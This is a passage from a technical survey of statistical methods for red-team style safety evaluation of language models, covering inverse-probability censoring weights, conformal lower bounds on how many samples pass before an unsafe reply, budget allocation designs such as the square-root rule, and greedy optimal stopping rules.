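In the last row, each event the evaluator sees adds 10 percentage points to the estimate, and in 37% of evaluations the evaluator sees no events and reports a rate of zero.

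Most of this loss comes from running fewer conversations. An evaluator who ran exactly 100 conversations and planned no others would have a typical error of 3.0 points, almost the same as in the third row. Weighting increases the error more when reach probabilities are very uneven. If 990 conversations are certain to run and ten have a reach probability of 1 in 100, those ten account for more than half of the variance.

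The evaluator can recover some precision by using the early turns of the short conversations. In the coin example, every conversation was certain to reach turn two, so all 20 early failures can count once, while the 30 later ones count twice. The total is again 80 out of 200, but the variance is about 16% lower. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* gives the general rule that a case's weight depends on the reach probability at the event or the cutoff, whichever comes first. A case cut short before that point gets a weight of zero.

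Predictions can also help. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) start with a predicted probability ρ that the outcome of interest will occur and correct it when they observe the outcome, using ρ + R(Y − ρ)/π. The average of this estimate is still p even if the predictions are poor, provided the evaluator makes each one before the run. Its variance is lowest when ρ equals the true probability. *CELEUS* combined predictions and labels in much the same way.

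### Why a hunch breaks the weights

The derivation relies on two conditions. One is that every reach probability is positive. If an evaluator ends all conversations after turn three, the reach probability of turn four is zero, and no weight can recover what would have happened there. Jiang and colleagues have the same limitation. All their answers share one token limit, so they make predictions only for budgets up to that limit.

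The other condition is *conditionally independent censoring*, which means that for a given prompt, the point at which the evaluator would stop is independent of the event time. That point may still depend on the prompt. For example, an evaluator can give prompts about weapons a higher reach probability than prompts about cooking, as long as each weight uses its own prompt's probability. The evaluator can also stop as soon as the event occurs, because the maximum length was already fixed and the event time is then known.

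Stopping on a hunch violates the condition. Suppose 200 conversations are still clean after turn two. In 100 of them the target model has started to give way, and 60% of these will fail by turn eight. In the other 100 it remains firm, and 10% will fail. The true rate is 70 in 200, or 35%. The evaluator can continue only half of the conversations and, wanting to find failures, continues 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second. They see 54 failures in the first group and 1 in the second. If they give each failure a weight of 2 because half of the conversations continued, they report 110 in 200, or 55%. An evaluator who instead continued 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second would report 15%.

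The weights would be correct if the evaluator had chosen at random whether to continue each conversation, with recorded probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, since 54/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 70. Rules that react to the replies can use such recorded probabilities, but the probability of a decision made on a hunch is unknown. If the evaluator always drops the firm conversations, the reach probability for that group is also zero.

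In medical studies, researchers usually have to assume that censoring is conditionally independent and estimate its probabilities from data. An evaluator can guarantee the independence and set the probabilities by design. Davidov and colleagues set a maximum number of samples for each prompt before sampling begins and warn that adjusting it in response to the replies would invalidate their calibration.

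### Building a lower predictive bound

So far we have used the weights to estimate a rate across many prompts. An evaluator may instead want a statement about a single new prompt, such as "at least 100 samples before the first unsafe one". A lower predictive bound L(X) gives such a number for each prompt X. At the 90% level, the event time T may fall below L(X) at most 10% of the time, a permitted error rate written as α.

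The evaluator first trains a model to predict *quantiles* of the event time. If each reply to a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the 10% quantile is 106 samples, because the chance of an unsafe reply before sample 106 is just under 10%. If the predictions were perfect, the evaluator could use the predicted 10% quantile as the bound.

Predictions are rarely that good. Suppose every prompt has a true unsafe probability of 1 in 1,000 but the model predicts 1 in 2,000. Its predicted 10% quantile is then 211 samples, but an unsafe reply comes earlier than that 19% of the time instead of 10%. The evaluator therefore needs a separate *calibration set* of prompts the model did not train on, to measure how often each predicted quantile is wrong.

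To check a bound of 211 on a calibration prompt, the evaluator has to be willing to draw up to 211 samples. Suppose they do this for each of 1,000 calibration prompts with probability one half. Every early unsafe reply they see then has a weight of 2:

| Quantile level | Predicted bound | Prompts with an earlier unsafe reply | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41 | 20 | 4.0% |
| 5% | 103 | 48 | 9.6% |
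| 6% | 124 | 58 | 11.6% |
| 10% | 211 | 95 | 19.0% |

The evaluator chooses the highest level whose estimated error is within the 10% allowance. Here that is the 5% level, which gives a bound of 103 samples, close to the ideal 106. In practice the search covers many more levels, and the bounds differ from prompt to prompt. The estimated error can also fall by chance as the level rises, so the evaluator also requires every lower level to be within the allowance.

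Calibration cannot make a poor model informative. If the model fails to distinguish risky prompts from harmless ones, the procedure has to lower the bounds for both. A bound of one sample is always valid but useless, because no event can occur earlier.

### From a fixed cutoff to known weights

This procedure comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to correct any model's predictions. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) extended conformal prediction to censored event times.

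They first considered treating each cut-off time as the event time. The resulting bound is valid, since the true event time can only be later, but it may be far too low. If events and stops both arrive at constant rates and stops are nine times as frequent, the bound is about a tenth of what it could be. For the prompt with an unsafe probability of 1 in 1,000, it would fall from 106 samples to about 11. Candès and colleagues prove that no method that works for every distribution of event and stopping times can avoid this problem, so a better bound requires some knowledge of how the stopping works.

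Their solution uses a fixed cutoff, such as 50 turns. They keep only cases whose maximum observation time is at least that long, and weight each one by the inverse of its probability of meeting that requirement. They then calibrate a bound that cannot exceed the cutoff. A higher cutoff permits higher bounds but leaves fewer cases and gives them larger weights.

In medical data, the weights have to be estimated. Candès and colleagues show that coverage is still approximately right if either the stopping probabilities or the predicted quantiles are accurate, a property called double robustness. In simulations with a coverage target of 90%, the standard survival models they tested mostly fell short. Treating cut-off times as event times met the target, but the bounds were close to zero. The weighted method came close to 90% and gave much more useful bounds.

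A single cutoff works badly when observation times vary. If half of the prompts have a maximum of 10 turns and the other half 100, a cutoff of 50 discards half of the data, while a cutoff of 10 limits every bound to 10. Gui, Hore and colleagues (2022), in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*, therefore use the candidate bound as the cutoff. A prompt with a maximum of 10 turns can then help to check a bound of 8, but not a bound of 80. The worked example uses this version, and the evaluator tests the quantile levels one at a time.

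Gui and colleagues divide the weighted number of errors by the total weight of the usable cases, so they need to know the weights only up to a constant factor. Very large weights made their basic method unstable in some simulations. They also tested a version that lowers any candidate bound that too few cases could reach. With 1,000 calibration cases, this is meant to keep every weight below about 7.

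Davidov and colleagues adapted this method to language models, where the evaluator sets the stopping probabilities and knows the weights exactly. They can therefore use a plain average over all n calibration prompts:

estimated error at level τ = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × 1{Tᵢ < q_τ(Xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ}.

Here q_τ(Xᵢ) is the predicted bound for prompt i, Cᵢ is the maximum number of samples the evaluator allows, and wᵢ is one divided by the probability that Cᵢ is at least the bound. The last factor is 1 if Cᵢ is at least the bound and the event came before the bound, and 0 otherwise. This is the single-toss estimator from before, applied to the event that the bound was wrong.

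### The guarantee and the largest weight

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the data used to build the bound,

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n],

where γ is the largest weight that any prompt can have. The probability on the left refers to a new prompt. An evaluator who sets δ to 5% accepts a 5% chance that an unlucky dataset produces a bound with lower coverage than the formula promises.

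The guarantee holds for any target model, no matter how inaccurate the predicted quantiles are. Replies to the same prompt may depend on one another in any way, so the result applies to conversations. But the prompts must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new prompt.

The last term is a possible shortfall in coverage, and for large weights it grows almost in proportion to γ. With a 90% target, δ at 5% and 20,000 calibration prompts, the guarantee is:

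| Largest weight | Possible shortfall | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 86.8% |
| 2 | 4.4 points | 85.6% |
| 10 | 17.5 points | 72.5% |

An evaluator who needs a 90% guarantee can lower α to make up for the shortfall. With a largest weight of 2, setting α to 5.6% is enough. With a largest weight of 10, the shortfall is bigger than the whole 10% allowance, so no choice of α would work without more calibration prompts. Davidov and colleagues therefore limit the largest weight when they choose reach probabilities, and also try to keep the average weight low.

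The formula gives a worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller. If all 20,000 prompts have a weight of 2 and the true error rate is 10%, the variance formula gives a typical error of only 0.3 percentage points in the estimated error rate. Measured coverage can therefore be near 90% even though the proof guarantees only 85.6%.

The theorem also leaves out the responses used to train the quantile model, which don't count towards the calibration budget. In their experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, Davidov and colleagues used half of 99,442 prompts for training and drew 500 responses to each, about 25 million of the roughly 30 million responses in the experiment. The trained model still needed calibration because its uncorrected bounds were too cautious on these prompts. On synthetic data, the uncorrected bounds failed to reach 90% coverage.

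### What a marginal guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is *marginal*, meaning it holds on average over all prompts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts are ordinary requests whose bounds hold 97% of the time, and the other 100 are jailbreak attempts whose bounds hold 27% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but the bounds usually fail on the jailbreak attempts, which are the prompts that matter most. The bound for a single prompt could be even less likely to hold.

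Selecting prompts by their bounds causes a similar problem. An evaluator might treat the prompts with the highest bounds as safe and skip further tests on them. Some of those bounds are high because the model underestimated the risk, so coverage within the selected group may be well below 90%. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that coverage holds within such groups. Maor Lotan and colleagues, who build upper bounds on the number of steps an AI agent needs to complete a task, likewise guarantee coverage only on average over a stream of tasks.

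Candès et al. and Gui et al. show that coverage will be approximately right for each kind of prompt if the quantile model is accurate for every kind. Good average coverage on the calibration set does not establish that coverage is right for each kind, because errors in different groups can cancel out. An evaluator who cares about jailbreaks can calibrate on jailbreak prompts alone, but needs many of them. With 1,000 prompts and a largest weight of 2, the possible shortfall in coverage under the formula is almost 20 percentage points.

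The bound's guarantee also applies only before a conversation starts. If the bound is 20 turns and the first 15 have been clean, the evaluator cannot conclude that the next five will be clean with a probability of 90%. Suppose the hazard for one prompt is zero for the first 15 turns and 2% on each later turn. A bound of 20 then holds about 92% of the time. For a different prompt with a hazard of 30% on turn 16, the same bound would hold at most 70% of the time. The guarantee is an average, so it allows for some prompts like that. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) addresses this by calibrating predictions among the cases that are still event-free at a chosen time, using each case's history up to then.

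## Fixing each conversation's length before it starts

Large censoring weights make a lower predictive bound unreliable, and the size of the weights depends on how the evaluator divides the budget among the calibration prompts. Davidov and colleagues compare four ways of dividing it, called Naive, Basic, Trimmed and Optimized. All four set a maximum number of samples for each prompt, its *length*, before the target model has replied to anything. Sampling ends at that length or at the first unsafe reply. The experiments used independent samples, but the designs apply equally to the turns of a conversation.

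### Random lengths

The Naive design draws every conversation's length from the same geometric distribution, regardless of the prompt. The distribution's mean equals the average budget per prompt, so an average of 100 samples gives a 1% chance of stopping after each one.

Very few prompts get a long run this way. To check a bound of 500, the evaluator needs prompts whose conversations are set to a length of at least 500. Only 0.66% of prompts meet this condition, so each of them has a weight of about 151.

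Much of the budget also goes to samples that cannot affect the result, because the estimated error at a given bound counts only prompts whose length reaches that bound. If the bound is 500, all the samples for a prompt with a length of 300 are wasted. A prompt with a length of 800 counts no more than one with a length of 500, so its samples after the 500th are also wasted, which leaves 0 and 500 as the only lengths worth choosing.

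The evaluator can therefore toss a biased coin for each prompt and either run it all the way to the bound or skip it. For the same average of 100 samples, the weights are far smaller:

| Bound to check | Chance of reaching it, random lengths | Weight | Chance of reaching it, run or skip | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 35% | 2.9 | 94% | 1.06 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 151 | 20% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 23,000 | 10% | 10 |

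This argument depends on the estimator. An unsafe reply on sample 200 proves that a bound of 500 was wrong even if the length was only 300, and an estimator that weights each event by the probability of reaching it would count that reply. Even with such an estimator, partial runs are worthwhile only if the hazard is higher early on, because the same number of samples then finds more events. If the hazard is constant, it is still best to run each conversation to the end or not at all.

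Intermediate lengths can also help when the evaluator checks several quantile levels, since a run too short for a high bound may be long enough for a lower one. The run-or-skip design gives up this information, but it needs only one weight per prompt, and that weight is valid at every level.

### How far to run a prompt

The evaluator has to choose the lengths before knowing which quantile level the calibration will select. Davidov and colleagues therefore run each prompt to its predicted quantile at the highest level they expect to need. They suggest the 20% level for a 90% target and a reasonably accurate model. If this level is too low, the bounds are lower than necessary but still valid, because the search for a level ends there.

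The experiments used a much higher level, about 56%. For a prompt with an unsafe probability of 1 in 1,000, this raises the length from 224 samples to 826, ignoring any cap, although the ideal bound is 106. The extra length protects against a model whose predicted quantiles are far too low, but the same budget covers fewer runs.

The budget calculation counts each run at its full length, even though sampling ends at the first unsafe reply. If the prediction is right, a run with a length of 826 uses only about 562 samples on average, leaving nearly a third of its allocation unused.

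### The square-root rule

The remaining choice is the reach probability π of each prompt. Suppose the candidate bound has the same probability c of being wrong for every prompt. The variance of the estimated error over n prompts is then

(c × mean weight − c²) / n,

so the evaluator should make the mean weight as small as the budget allows. With ℓᵢ for the length of prompt i and B for the budget, the Optimized design solves this problem:

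minimise (1/n) × Σ 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ ℓᵢπᵢ ≤ B and 0 < πᵢ ≤ 1.

The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Raising πᵢ by a small amount ε lowers the weight 1/πᵢ by about ε/πᵢ² and costs ℓᵢε samples in expectation. The reduction per sample is therefore 1/(ℓᵢπᵢ²). If this figure were higher for one prompt than for another, the evaluator could lower the mean weight by moving samples to the first prompt. At the optimum it must be equal for all prompts, which gives

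πᵢ = k/√ℓᵢ,

with the same constant k for every prompt. If the formula gives a probability above 1, the evaluator sets it to 1. The expected cost rises with k, so a simple numerical search finds the value that uses exactly the whole budget.

A prompt that is four times as long is thus half as likely to run, but receives twice as many samples in expectation. This is a compromise between two simpler rules. Giving every prompt the same probability of running lets long prompts take most of the budget, while the Basic design gives every prompt an equal share of the budget, so long prompts rarely run.

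Take two prompts with lengths of 100 and 400 and a total budget of 250. The square-root rule sets the probabilities to k/10 and k/20, at an expected cost of 10k + 20k = 30k. Setting this equal to 250 gives k = 8.33:

| Rule | π for length 100 | π for length 400 | Mean weight | Expected samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 250 |
| Equal shares (Basic) | 1 | 0.31 | 2.1 | 225 |
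| Square root (Optimized) | 0.83 | 0.42 | 1.8 | 250 |

Basic does worst here mainly because it leaves some samples unused. It allots 125 samples to each prompt, but the short one can use only 100. Giving the other 25 to the long prompt would raise that prompt's probability to 0.375 and lower the mean weight to 1.83, almost the optimum.

The square-root rule helps more when the lengths differ more. If they are all equal, the three rules are identical. If half are 100 and half are 400, and the budget is too small for any probability to reach 1, the mean weight is 10% lower than under either alternative. With lengths of 100 and 10,000, it is 40% lower. The typical error falls by less, about 5% and 23% respectively, because it grows roughly with the square root of the mean weight.

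The rule is optimal only if every prompt's bound is equally likely to be wrong, which would be true if the model predicted the quantiles perfectly. In general, the variance is lowest when π is proportional to √(cᵢ/ℓᵢ), where cᵢ is the probability that the bound for prompt i is wrong. An evaluator who knew which predictions were too optimistic would run those prompts more often, but evaluators use calibration to find those errors.

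### The cap on lengths

Very safe prompts have very large predicted quantiles. At an unsafe probability of 1 in a million, the 56% quantile is about 826,000 samples. With an average budget of 100 per prompt, Basic would run such a prompt once in 8,260 attempts and give it a weight of 8,260.

The Trimmed design prevents this by capping every predicted quantile at M samples, and otherwise works like Basic. Optimized combines the same cap with the square-root rule. Davidov and colleagues prove that under both designs no weight can exceed M divided by the average budget per prompt, or 1 if that is larger. With an average budget of 100 samples, a cap of 1,000 limits the weights to 10 and a cap of 200 limits them to 2. In the two-prompt example, a cap of 400 limits them to 3.2. The largest weight there is 3.2 with equal shares and 2.4 under the square-root rule.

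The drawback is that no bound can be higher than the cap. The ideal bound for the prompt with a risk of 1 in a million is about 105,000 samples, but with a cap of 1,000 the evaluator can report at most 1,000. This bound is correct 99.9% of the time, but it doesn't distinguish the prompt from one that is 50 times riskier. To raise the cap without allowing larger weights, the evaluator needs a larger budget.

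The 90% target is an average, so the cap also lets the bounds for riskier prompts fail slightly more often, up to 11.1% of the time if a tenth of prompts are this safe.

### The synthetic experiment

Davidov and colleagues first tested the designs on 100,000 artificial prompts with known unsafe probabilities. The probability was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for 90% of the prompts, and between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. They trained the quantile model on 45,000 prompts, with 500 simulated outputs for each, and used another 45,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. Even the riskiest prompts produce an unsafe output only about once in 1,000 outputs, so the model's predictions had large errors.

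They kept the data split fixed and repeated the calibration 20 times with new random lengths and outputs. The spread across runs therefore measures how much the bounds depend on luck during calibration. The target was 90% coverage, and the cap limited the weights to 10:

| Design | Coverage | Variability between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | far too low at small budgets, too high at larger ones | not stable across budgets |
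| Basic | around 90% at medium and large budgets | high |
| Trimmed | close to 90% | lower than Basic |
| Optimized | close to 90% | lowest of the four |

Naive probably fell short at small budgets because so few prompts reached the bounds. If none of those few has an early unsafe reply, the estimated error is zero and the search moves on to a level that is too high. The coverage theorem doesn't rule this out because it guarantees nothing with such large weights. Even with weights of at most 10 and 45,000 calibration prompts, it guarantees only 78.3% coverage with 95% confidence, so Trimmed and Optimized did much better than this guarantee.

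Repeating the experiment with 20 new splits of the calibration and test data gave similar results at average budgets from 10 to 1,200 samples per prompt. At the smallest budget, however, coverage averaged over all the prompts must have been at least 96%, rather than close to 90%, and the bounds were valid mainly because they were low. The cap at that budget is 100 samples, and even a prompt with a risk of 1 in 1,000 has no unsafe reply before sample 100 in 90.6% of cases.

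Larger budgets allowed higher caps, which made the bounds more informative. The bounds from Optimized approached those of an oracle that knew every prompt's true 10% quantile. They also approached those from calibration with an unlimited budget, although unlimited calibration varied less between runs. Basic gave higher bounds than the capped designs, but its coverage was less stable.

Comparing Trimmed with Optimized isolates the effect of the square-root rule, because the two differ only in their reach probabilities. At an average budget of 1,000 samples, Optimized with weights of up to 100 had about the same variability as Trimmed with weights of up to 10. The evaluator could therefore raise the cap from 10,000 to 100,000 samples without losing stability, and the bounds were much more informative. The benefit is larger than the two-prompt example suggests, which is consistent with the wide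 range of lengths in these data.

### The experiment with a language model

In the second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B was given the first halves of sentences from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and completed them. A classifier called Detoxify then labeled each completion as toxic or not. Davidov and colleagues used 50% of the prompts for training, 10% for validation, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. They calibrated five times on the same split, with a 90% target and weights of at most 2.

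Optimized stayed close to 90% coverage at every budget, and its results varied little between runs. Naive gave invalid bounds at small budgets, and its results varied widely. As the budget grew, Optimized's bounds rose above the overcautious uncalibrated bounds and approached Naive's.

The coverage figures for Optimized are also more exact than those for the other two methods. The researchers stopped sampling each test prompt at 2,400 samples. Optimized's bounds never exceeded that limit, so the researchers could always check whether an unsafe reply came before the bound. The other methods' bounds could exceed it, so for those the researchers could give only a range for the true coverage.

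Optimized differs from Naive in its run-or-skip choice, its cap and its square-root rule. The experiment on real data did not include Basic or Trimmed, so it cannot show how much each difference contributed. The synthetic results suggest that the cap accounts for much of the improvement in coverage, and that the square-root rule mainly reduces the remaining variability.

The comparison with Naive also matched planned budgets rather than computing time. The researchers' code skipped the samples that Naive would have wasted, but Naive's reported budget in the synthetic experiment includes them. On the real data, with an average budget of 1,200 samples, calibration took 0.9 hours for Naive and 1.8 hours for Optimized on the same number of processors. The low predicted quantiles in this dataset also shortened Naive's runs. If an evaluator used the skipped samples to run more prompts, the result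 would be close to Basic.

### No reaction to the replies

In the Optimized design, the constant k depends on the lengths of all the prompts, so adding one very long prompt to the calibration set lowers the reach probability of every other prompt that is not already certain to run. Apart from stopping at the event itself, the evaluator makes every decision before the first reply, and so cannot drop a conversation that looks hopeless or extend one that is close to failure. A skipped prompt also produces no replies, which reduces breadth. With lengths of 100 and 400, the evaluator skips the longer prompt 58% of the time.

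Maor Lotan and colleagues adapt the run-or-skip choice to agent tasks that arrive one at a time. Their method, PROBE, either runs the agent up to a predicted upper bound or skips the task. Unused budget carries over, so with an allowance of 25 steps per task, a first task with a bound of 10 steps can run for certain and leave 15 steps for later tasks. PROBE also chooses the reach probability differently, by simulating how each candidate value would affect the gap between actual and target coverage.

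In tests on software engineering and document retrieval with a 90% coverage target, PROBE came closer to the target than a simpler calibrated method and gave tighter bounds. The two methods also adjusted their bounds differently after each task, so the improvement may not come from the budget allocation. PROBE learns from earlier tasks, but it fixes the length of the current one before the agent's first step.

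In the earlier example, half of the 200 conversations have a 60% chance of failing later and half have a 10% chance. If the prompts look alike at the start, a static design has to give both groups the same chance of continuing, such as one half. An evaluator who had seen the first two turns could instead use probabilities of 0.71 for the first group and 0.29 for the second. The same number of conversations would continue on average, but the variance of the estimated failure rate would be about 20% lower. DAPRO, a later method, uses the replies to set such probabilities while keeping the weights known.

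## Rules that look one step ahead

The simplest stopping rule that uses the model's replies is a *greedy rule*. After each reply, it continues if the expected gain from the next turn exceeds the cost of that turn, and stops otherwise. It ignores everything after that turn.

If Yₙ is the value of what the evaluator has gained by turn n minus what they have paid, the greedy rule stops at the first turn where

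Yₙ ≥ E[Yₙ₊₁ | replies so far].

In a single conversation, a greedy rule can stop too soon but never too late. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, explains that whenever the rule continues, continuing is right, because taking one more turn and then stopping is better than stopping now. When the rule stops, a longer plan might still have been better than stopping.

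An evaluator with several prompts or conversations can also use a greedy rule to choose between them. The evaluator samples the next turn from the one with the largest expected gain, or the largest expected gain per unit of cost if turns differ in cost.

### Three measures of gain

An evaluator looking for failures can measure the gain from another turn by the hazard, which is the chance that the next turn produces the first unsafe reply. If they would run at most 20 turns to see one unsafe reply, the greedy rule continues as long as the hazard is above 5%.

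An evaluator who wants to estimate a rate can use the expected fall in variance instead. With a uniform prior and n independent samples of a prompt, one more sample reduces the variance of the estimated unsafe rate by an average of 1/(n + 3) of its current value. After eight samples, the expected fall is almost three times as large for a prompt with four unsafe replies as for a prompt with none. A prompt with eight unsafe replies is the most likely to produce another, but its expected fall in variance is the same as for a prompt with none.

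The third measure is the *expected value of information*, the average improvement in a decision from seeing one more result. Suppose an evaluator will report a prompt as a failure if its expected unsafe rate is above 10%, and has seen 20 replies, all safe. With a uniform prior, the expected rate is 1/22, or 4.5%. One unsafe reply would raise it to 8.7%, which would not change the decision, so the next sample has no value and the greedy rule stops. Two unsafe replies in a row would raise the expected rate to 12.5% and change the decision, but a one-step calculation leaves out this possibility.

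### Choosing the next prompt by its effect on variance

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fall in variance to decide which prompt to sample next. Each sample is a complete reply or agent run that starts afresh, so the method chooses between independent samples, not between turns.

Each prompt has an unknown pass rate, with its own prior and posterior. The goal is to estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold, such as 90%. If q is the posterior probability that a prompt exceeds the threshold, the variance of this count is the sum of q(1 − q) over all prompts. A prompt adds the most variance when q is one half, and almost none once its pass rate is clearly above or below the threshold.

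For each prompt, the greedy version calculates how far q(1 − q) would fall after a pass and after a failure, and weights the two results by the prompt's expected pass rate. It then samples the prompt with the largest expected fall. With a threshold of 50% and a uniform prior, the calculation gives:

| Results so far | Expected pass rate | q(1 − q) now | Expected fall from one more sample |
|---|---|---|---|
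| None | 50% | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 2 passes, 1 failure | 60% | 0.215 | 0.023 |
| 3 passes | 80% | 0.059 | 0.004 |

*Thompson sampling* replaces the expected pass rate with a random draw from the posterior. It therefore sometimes samples a prompt that the greedy version would skip, which protects against settling too early on a wrong estimate.

Kher and colleagues compared both versions with round-robin sampling, which goes through the prompts in order. They recorded a pool of replies for every prompt and replayed the three methods on it 1,000 times. The four benchmarks covered a judge's preference between two models (MT-Bench), household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), web-search questions (GAIA) and refusals of harmful requests (JailbreakBench). The savings below show how much less budget the greedy version needed to match round-robin's error at the end of the test, which was 15 samples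 per prompt on ALFWorld and GAIA and 50 on the other two:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Threshold | Samples saved | Prompts reached with a budget of one sample per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 75% | 48% | 100% |
| ALFWorld | 15 | 90% | 47% | 66% |
| GAIA | 27 | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The greedy version did slightly better than Thompson sampling, so deliberate exploration seems to add little here.

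The size of greedy sampling's advantage on the two agent benchmarks depends on how error is measured. Kher and colleagues first measured it against the posterior from all the recorded replies. With ten samples per prompt, round-robin's error was 3.4 times that of greedy sampling on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When they instead measured error against a plain count of the prompts whose recorded pass rate exceeded the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02. They attribute this to noise in the count, since each task had only 20 recorded replies. The experiment therefore shows that greedy sampling gets closer sooner to the answer the full set of recordings would give, but for agent tasks it is weak evidence that the estimate is closer to the truth. On MT-Bench, the ratio was about 1.4 on both measures.

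JailbreakBench was the exception because the model refused nearly all the requests nearly every time. With a uniform prior, an evaluator needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate exceeds 95%. Almost every prompt needed that many samples, so choosing which prompt to sample next could save little. For a threshold of 80%, 13 refusals are enough, and the evaluator can then concentrate on the few doubtful prompts. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the greedy version saved 54% to 84% of the samples.

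Greedy sampling also left some prompts unsampled at small budgets. On JailbreakBench, a budget of 100 samples reached only about 26 of the 100 prompts, and it took 400 samples to reach them all. On the other benchmarks, a budget of two samples per prompt was enough to reach every prompt. The delay comes from the prior used in the experiments. Under that prior, the first sample of a new prompt reduces the variance by 0.019 on average, but after one refusal, a second sample of the same prompt reduces it by 0.023. The greedy version therefore samples the same prompt again before trying a new one. An evaluator whose budget allows only one sample per harmful request would do better to try every request once.

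With this target, the method soon stops sampling a prompt that the model refuses half the time, because that rate is clearly below a threshold of 95%. A safety evaluator may still want to know the rate precisely. The method also has no stopping rule, but an evaluator can add one by ending the test when no further sample is expected to reduce the variance enough to be worth taking.

### When one step is enough

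In optimal stopping theory, the greedy rule is the best possible rule for *monotone* problems. A problem is monotone if, once the greedy rule would stop, it would also stop at every later turn, whatever the later replies are. If Aₙ is the set of histories in which the greedy rule would stop at turn n, the condition is A₀ ⊂ A₁ ⊂ A₂ ⊂ …

The proof works backward from the horizon. Suppose the greedy rule would stop now, and therefore at every later turn. With one turn left, that turn is not worth sampling. With two turns left, continuing would mean sampling one turn and then stopping, which is not worthwhile either. Repeating this argument back to the current turn shows that stopping now is best. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems* (2017) adds that in the monotone case the same rule is optimal for every horizon, so the evaluator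 does not need to know how long the conversation could run.

Searching for the best of several independent replies is a monotone problem, because the highest score so far never falls and so the expected improvement from one more reply never rises. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) studies this problem in systems that generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. An evaluator looking for the most harmful reply to a prompt has the same problem if the judge gives a severity score. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each reply costs 0.02 on the same scale. If the highest score so far is m, one more reply improves on it by (1 − m)²/2 on average. This equals the cost when m = 0.8, so the evaluator should stop at the first score of 0.8 or more, which takes five replies on average.

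This calculation requires knowing how scores are distributed. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the stopping threshold from the replies and use an upper confidence bound on it, so that early errors tend to make the rule continue sampling. In tests on two datasets, the rule needed 15% to 35% fewer replies on average to reach the same reward as sampling a fixed number.

The search for an unsafe reply in one conversation is monotone if the hazard never rises, because once the next turn isn't worth taking, no later turn will be. Sampling one prompt repeatedly is also monotone if the prompt's unsafe rate is constant but unknown. With a uniform prior on that rate, the predicted chance of an unsafe reply after n clean samples is 1/(n + 2), which falls with every clean sample. If finding an unsafe reply is worth 20 samples, the best rule under that prior is to stop after 18 clean ones.

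A rising hazard violates the condition. In the earlier example, the hazard is 1% on each of the first four turns and 20% on each of the next four. Suppose again that an unsafe reply is worth 20 turns. The first turn has an expected gain of 0.2 turns, less than the one turn it uses, so an evaluator following the greedy rule never starts. An evaluator who samples up to eight turns, stopping at the first unsafe reply, finds one 61% of the time, for an expected gain of 12.1 turns, and uses 6.8 turns on average.

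When an evaluator is estimating a rate, the condition can fail even if the rate is constant, because a rare event can suddenly make further sampling worthwhile. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example in which the evaluator expects about one event per 100 observations, and the penalty for each observation is slightly larger than the reduction in variance expected from it. The greedy rule and a rule that looks two steps ahead both stop before the first observation. But taking one observation, and then 40 more only if the first contains an event, is better than not sampling. The first observation occasionally contains an event, which shows that the rate is probably higher than expected and that there is much more variance to remove.

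In *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems*, Ano (2026) finds a similar difficulty in problems where the aim is to stop at the last success in a series. If the decision-maker has to learn the success probability along the way, the problem is generally no longer monotone, and the best rule requires backward induction, which the next section explains.

Ano also shows that a problem can be monotone with one stop but not with two. In the example, the decision-maker can take a reward of 1 before a coin toss. The later rewards are 3, 1 and 0 after heads, and 0, 4 and 5 after tails. The greedy rule is optimal if the decision-maker can take only one reward. If they can take two, the rule takes the 1 and one later reward, for an average total of 5, but waiting for the toss and taking two later rewards would average 6.5. An evaluator who can pay for two expert reviews during a conversation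 has this kind of problem, so a rule that works well for one review may use the first of two reviews too early.

Few stopping problems are monotone. According to *A General Method for Finding the Optimal Threshold in Discrete Time* (2017), there is no hope of monotonicity in most non-trivial cases of the problem it studies. Conversations are close to monotone where the measured hazard stayed flat, or peaked at the start and then fell. They are not monotone for models whose hazard has two separate peaks, because a greedy rule may stop in the dip between them.

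### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

The monotone case concerns when to stop. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) prove a weaker but more widely applicable guarantee for choosing among many possible tests.

Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected gain from test e after the results ψ. The guarantee has two premises:

- *Adaptive monotonicity*: no test has a negative expected gain, so Δ(e | ψ) ≥ 0.
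- *Adaptive submodularity*: further results never increase the expected gain from a test, so Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more.

The second premise is a form of diminishing returns. If both premises hold, a greedy rule that chooses k tests achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best adaptive rule achieves with k tests.

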